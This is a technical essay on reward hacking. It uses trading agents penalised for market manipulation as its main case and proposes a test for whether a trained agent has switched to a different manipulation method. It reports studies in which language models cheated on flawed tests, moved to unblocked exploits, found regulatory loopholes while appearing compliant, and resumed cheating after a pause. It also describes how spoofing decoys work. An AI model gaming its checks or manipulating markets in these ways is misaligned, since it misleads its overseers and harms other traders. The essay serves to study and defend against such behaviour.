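Leaving something out of a reward is sometimes harmless. Suppose a robot can clean three equally valuable rooms, but its reward counts only the attic and the bedroom. This reward never ranks two sets of cleaned rooms in the opposite order from their true value. If the reward counts only the attic, however, the robot prefers cleaning the attic alone to cleaning both of the other rooms, which is twice as valuable.

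Even the harmless case depends on the robot having a short list of options. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the agent may also act at random, the rewards are hackable unless they rank all strategies identically or one of them gives every strategy the same score. Suppose honest trading scores 100 on both rewards, open spoofing scores 0 on both, and a subtler scheme has a true score of 20 but a stand-in score of 60. Both rewards rank these three strategies in the same order. But an agent that trades honestly in 40% of sessions and spoofs openly in the rest scores 40 on both. This mixed strategy ranks above the subtler scheme on the true reward but below it on the stand-in. The problem remains even if we consider only strategies that score well, or only those that are nearly free of randomness.

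If the agent must choose from a finite list of strategies, there is always a useful, unhackable stand-in for the true objective, but the designer's penalty may not be one.

The definition is strict because it includes conflicts between strategies that training might never reach. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". They recommend limiting the available strategies or the amount of optimisation, and validating a learned policy before deploying it. A designer who penalises only some forms of manipulation therefore cannot expect a general proof that the penalty is safe, and has to test the trained agent.

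### Whether trained models still do this

The clearest recent evidence comes from programming. Beigi, Jin and Huang trained a language model on incomplete software tests that it could pass in three illegitimate ways (*Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, 2026). When about 40% of its solutions were cheating, they made copies of the model and blocked two of the three methods in each. After 60 more training steps, the remaining method accounted for 85% to 91% of the cheating. The copies used it in 49% to 61% of their solutions, so blocking the other two methods had not reduced total cheating below its earlier level.

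The researchers trained another copy on complete tests, and its cheating fell to 3%. When they brought back the flawed tests 80 steps later, cheating returned to 25% within 22 steps, compared with 164 steps the first time.

Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, trained models in 72 simulated regulatory systems, including one based on an SEC rule about insiders' trading plans. Whenever a model exploited a loophole, the simulation added a rule against it. In five systems that ran for 100 rounds, the model kept finding loopholes, and its later strategies often used the same exploit but looked more compliant. Multiplying the penalties by as much as 20 delayed the first loophole but barely changed how many known loopholes the model eventually found.

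That result is weaker evidence about large penalties than it seems. The penalties applied to outcomes such as an account suspension, so a loophole that avoided those outcomes drew no penalty, however large the multiple. The simulation also gave no reward to strategies that broke an added rule, which pushed the model towards new loopholes. A designer who adds penalties one at a time creates similar pressure.

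Not every model behaves this way. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) found that nearly all the current coding models tested on hard problems tried to find the answer instead of working it out, and many tried another route when one was closed, but Claude Opus 4.8 did not. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reported exploit rates from 0% to 13.9% across models.

Penalties can also work. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), a fixed penalty for detected cheating let the model's true performance recover and keep improving. That method requires a way to detect cheating, which a designer lacks for an unfamiliar form of manipulation. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) adds penalties during training as new problems appear. This reduced reward hacking, but the method can respond only to behavior that already shows in the model's outputs.

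Evidence from trading agents is more limited. Zhou and colleagues removed the effect of their institution's wash trades but did not retrain the institution afterwards, so their experiment does not test whether it would switch to another form of manipulation.

### Whether human traders switch

Arbital notes that people also respond to new laws by finding conduct that is close to what was banned but still technically legal. But there is little evidence that enforcement against one form of market manipulation moved traders to another.

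Ahn, Jennings and Jia studied insider trading, a different offence from market manipulation. After the SEC announced a case, insiders at other firms in the same industry traded 13% more by value just before their own firms' earnings announcements. The researchers suggest that these insiders expected the SEC to be too busy to bring another case in their industry, since 90% of the industries it targeted between 2001 and 2019 had only one case in the year they were targeted. The same misconduct appears to have moved to other people. The paper cites earlier research that found that colleagues of accused insiders were deterred.

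The Jane Street case is closer to a change of method, because SEBI alleges that the firm's trades after the exchange's warning moved a different index. But the firm denies manipulation, and a single disputed case cannot show how common such switching is. The finding that spoofing fell after the SEC published litigation releases does not settle the question either, because spoofing would also have fallen if traders had switched to another method.

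### A substitution test

The table sets out a procedure for testing directly whether a trading agent has switched to another form of manipulation, and the result at each step that should count as failure.

| Step | Failure |
|---|---|
| Fix an honest reference strategy before training the agent | The reference lacks information or order types the agent has, or nobody can explain why its orders are lawful |
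| Retrain the agent under the penalty several times | Any version still breaks the rule, or the firm reports only its best version |
| Compare profit and other traders' losses with the reference | A group of traders loses clearly more alongside the agent |
| Require an account of any extra profit | Part of the profit remains unexplained |
| Score the agent with measures kept out of training | The penalised measure improves and the others do not |
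| Repeat in different markets and after every retraining | The agent fails in any market it is meant to trade in |

*Correlated Proxies* (2024) supports starting from a reference strategy, because it defines reward hacking as doing worse on the true reward than a base policy, such as ordinary human driving for a self-driving car. The honest strategy can set a similar standard for a trading agent. One way to build it is to train a second agent in a simulator where other traders ignore its resting orders, so that decoys earn nothing. Someone still has to check its trades, because it could learn manipulation that does not depend on the order book.

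Suppose the agent has to buy 10,000 shares, and the designer charges it 250 dollars for each large order it cancels. The reference pays 200 dollars above the starting midpoint. In this invented example, the averages per session, in dollars except for the first row, are:

| | Reference | Agent before the penalty | Agent after retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large orders cancelled | 0 | 1 | 0.05 |
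| Cost above the midpoint | 200 | 0 | 20 |
| Agent's gain over the reference | 0 | 200 | 180 |
| Change for traders who read the book | 0 | −240 | −250 |
| Change for all other traders | 0 | 40 | 70 |

The penalised measure has fallen by 95%, but the traders who read the book lose slightly more than before. If the judge had combined the results of everyone except the agent, their total loss would seem to have fallen from 200 dollars to 180. Further training under the same penalty is unlikely to help, because the new strategy scores −32.50 after the penalty, which is higher than the reference's −200.

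The extra 180 dollars does not prove manipulation. The firm might explain the difference by saying that the agent spreads its purchases over the session, and the judge can check this by letting the reference do the same. If the reference's cost falls to 130 dollars, the explanation accounts for 70 dollars and leaves 110 unexplained. The judge should also recalculate the other traders' losses against the improved reference, since some of those losses may come from lawful trading. The guided agents in Byrd's experiment, which earned about forty times as much as the honest program, would need such an explanation to pass this check. The profit in this comparison should include the firm's gains in other markets.

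Agents trained against a detector can learn to evade it, so the firm must not use the measures for the fifth step in the reward or to choose between versions of the agent. If the firm adds one of these measures to the penalty after a failed test, it must replace that measure for the next test.

Training results vary by chance, and *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends that reports of reward hacking state the number of independent runs and whether the behavior persists once the loophole is closed. Even if ten retrained versions all pass, the 95% upper confidence limit for the share of training runs that would fail is about 26%. The result can also depend on when in training the agent is tested. In *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026), a model stopped cheating when its attempts kept failing, tried to solve the problems properly, and then resumed cheating with a different strategy. A test during the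 period without cheating would have missed that the finished model cheats.

### Why one market is not enough

The best way to spoof depends on liquidity, or how easily traders can buy and sell without moving the price. In *The Effect of Liquidity on the Spoofability of Financial Markets* (2024), Gu, Wang and colleagues simulated nine markets that differed only in how closely a market maker spaced its orders and how far from the share's estimated value it placed them. Each market also had a spoofer, 12 traders who used recent orders to set their prices, and 12 who ignored the order book. The spoofer always posted a decoy order to buy 200 units just below the best bid, along with a genuine order to sell one unit. Gu and colleagues compared three ways of pricing the genuine order: one price step above estimated value, the best fixed distance for each market, and a distance chosen by reinforcement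 learning.

In the most liquid market, the best fixed distance was 10 price steps above estimated value, and the spoofer made many sales at a small profit. In the least liquid market, it was 140 steps, and the spoofer made fewer sales at a much larger profit. When liquidity was low, both of the stronger strategies did more damage to the traders who read the order book. The market maker's sell orders explain much of the difference. Orders close to the share's value counteract the decoy's effect on other traders' estimates and undercut the spoofer's own sell order.

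A judge who tests an agent only in the most liquid market could approve one that would do serious harm in a thinly traded share. Running the same trained agent in a thin market may not be enough, because it may never have learned what is profitable there, so the judge should retrain it in each kind of market.

The simplest spoofer also shows why the judge should not rely on losses alone. It posted decoys throughout, but it sold at such low prices that the traders who read the order book generally earned more than they did without a spoofer, except in the least liquid markets. Gu and colleagues compared each market with one that had no spoofer. Comparing the spoofer with a trader that made the same low offers without decoys would have separated the effect of the deception from the benefit of the low prices.

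Spoofing can also become more profitable when an agent trades faster. In the most liquid market, a spoofer that could update its orders about every 50 time steps earned 34.5% more than one that did so about every 167 steps. The difference was 12.6% in the least liquid market. An agent that passes at one speed needs another test if the firm gives it a faster connection.

The judge should also use a different simulator from the one used to train the agent. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) applies Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking to models of the environment. A strategy that looks better in one model can be worse in another. An agent may pass the check in its training simulator because the simulated traders there barely react to the new form of manipulation.

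Testing many markets also produces false alarms. Nine markets and two groups of traders make 18 comparisons. If each has a 5% chance of wrongly indicating harm and they are independent, an honest agent fails at least one 60% of the time. Setting the threshold at about 0.3% per comparison lowers the overall rate to roughly 5%, but the judge then needs more simulated sessions to detect the same amount of harm.
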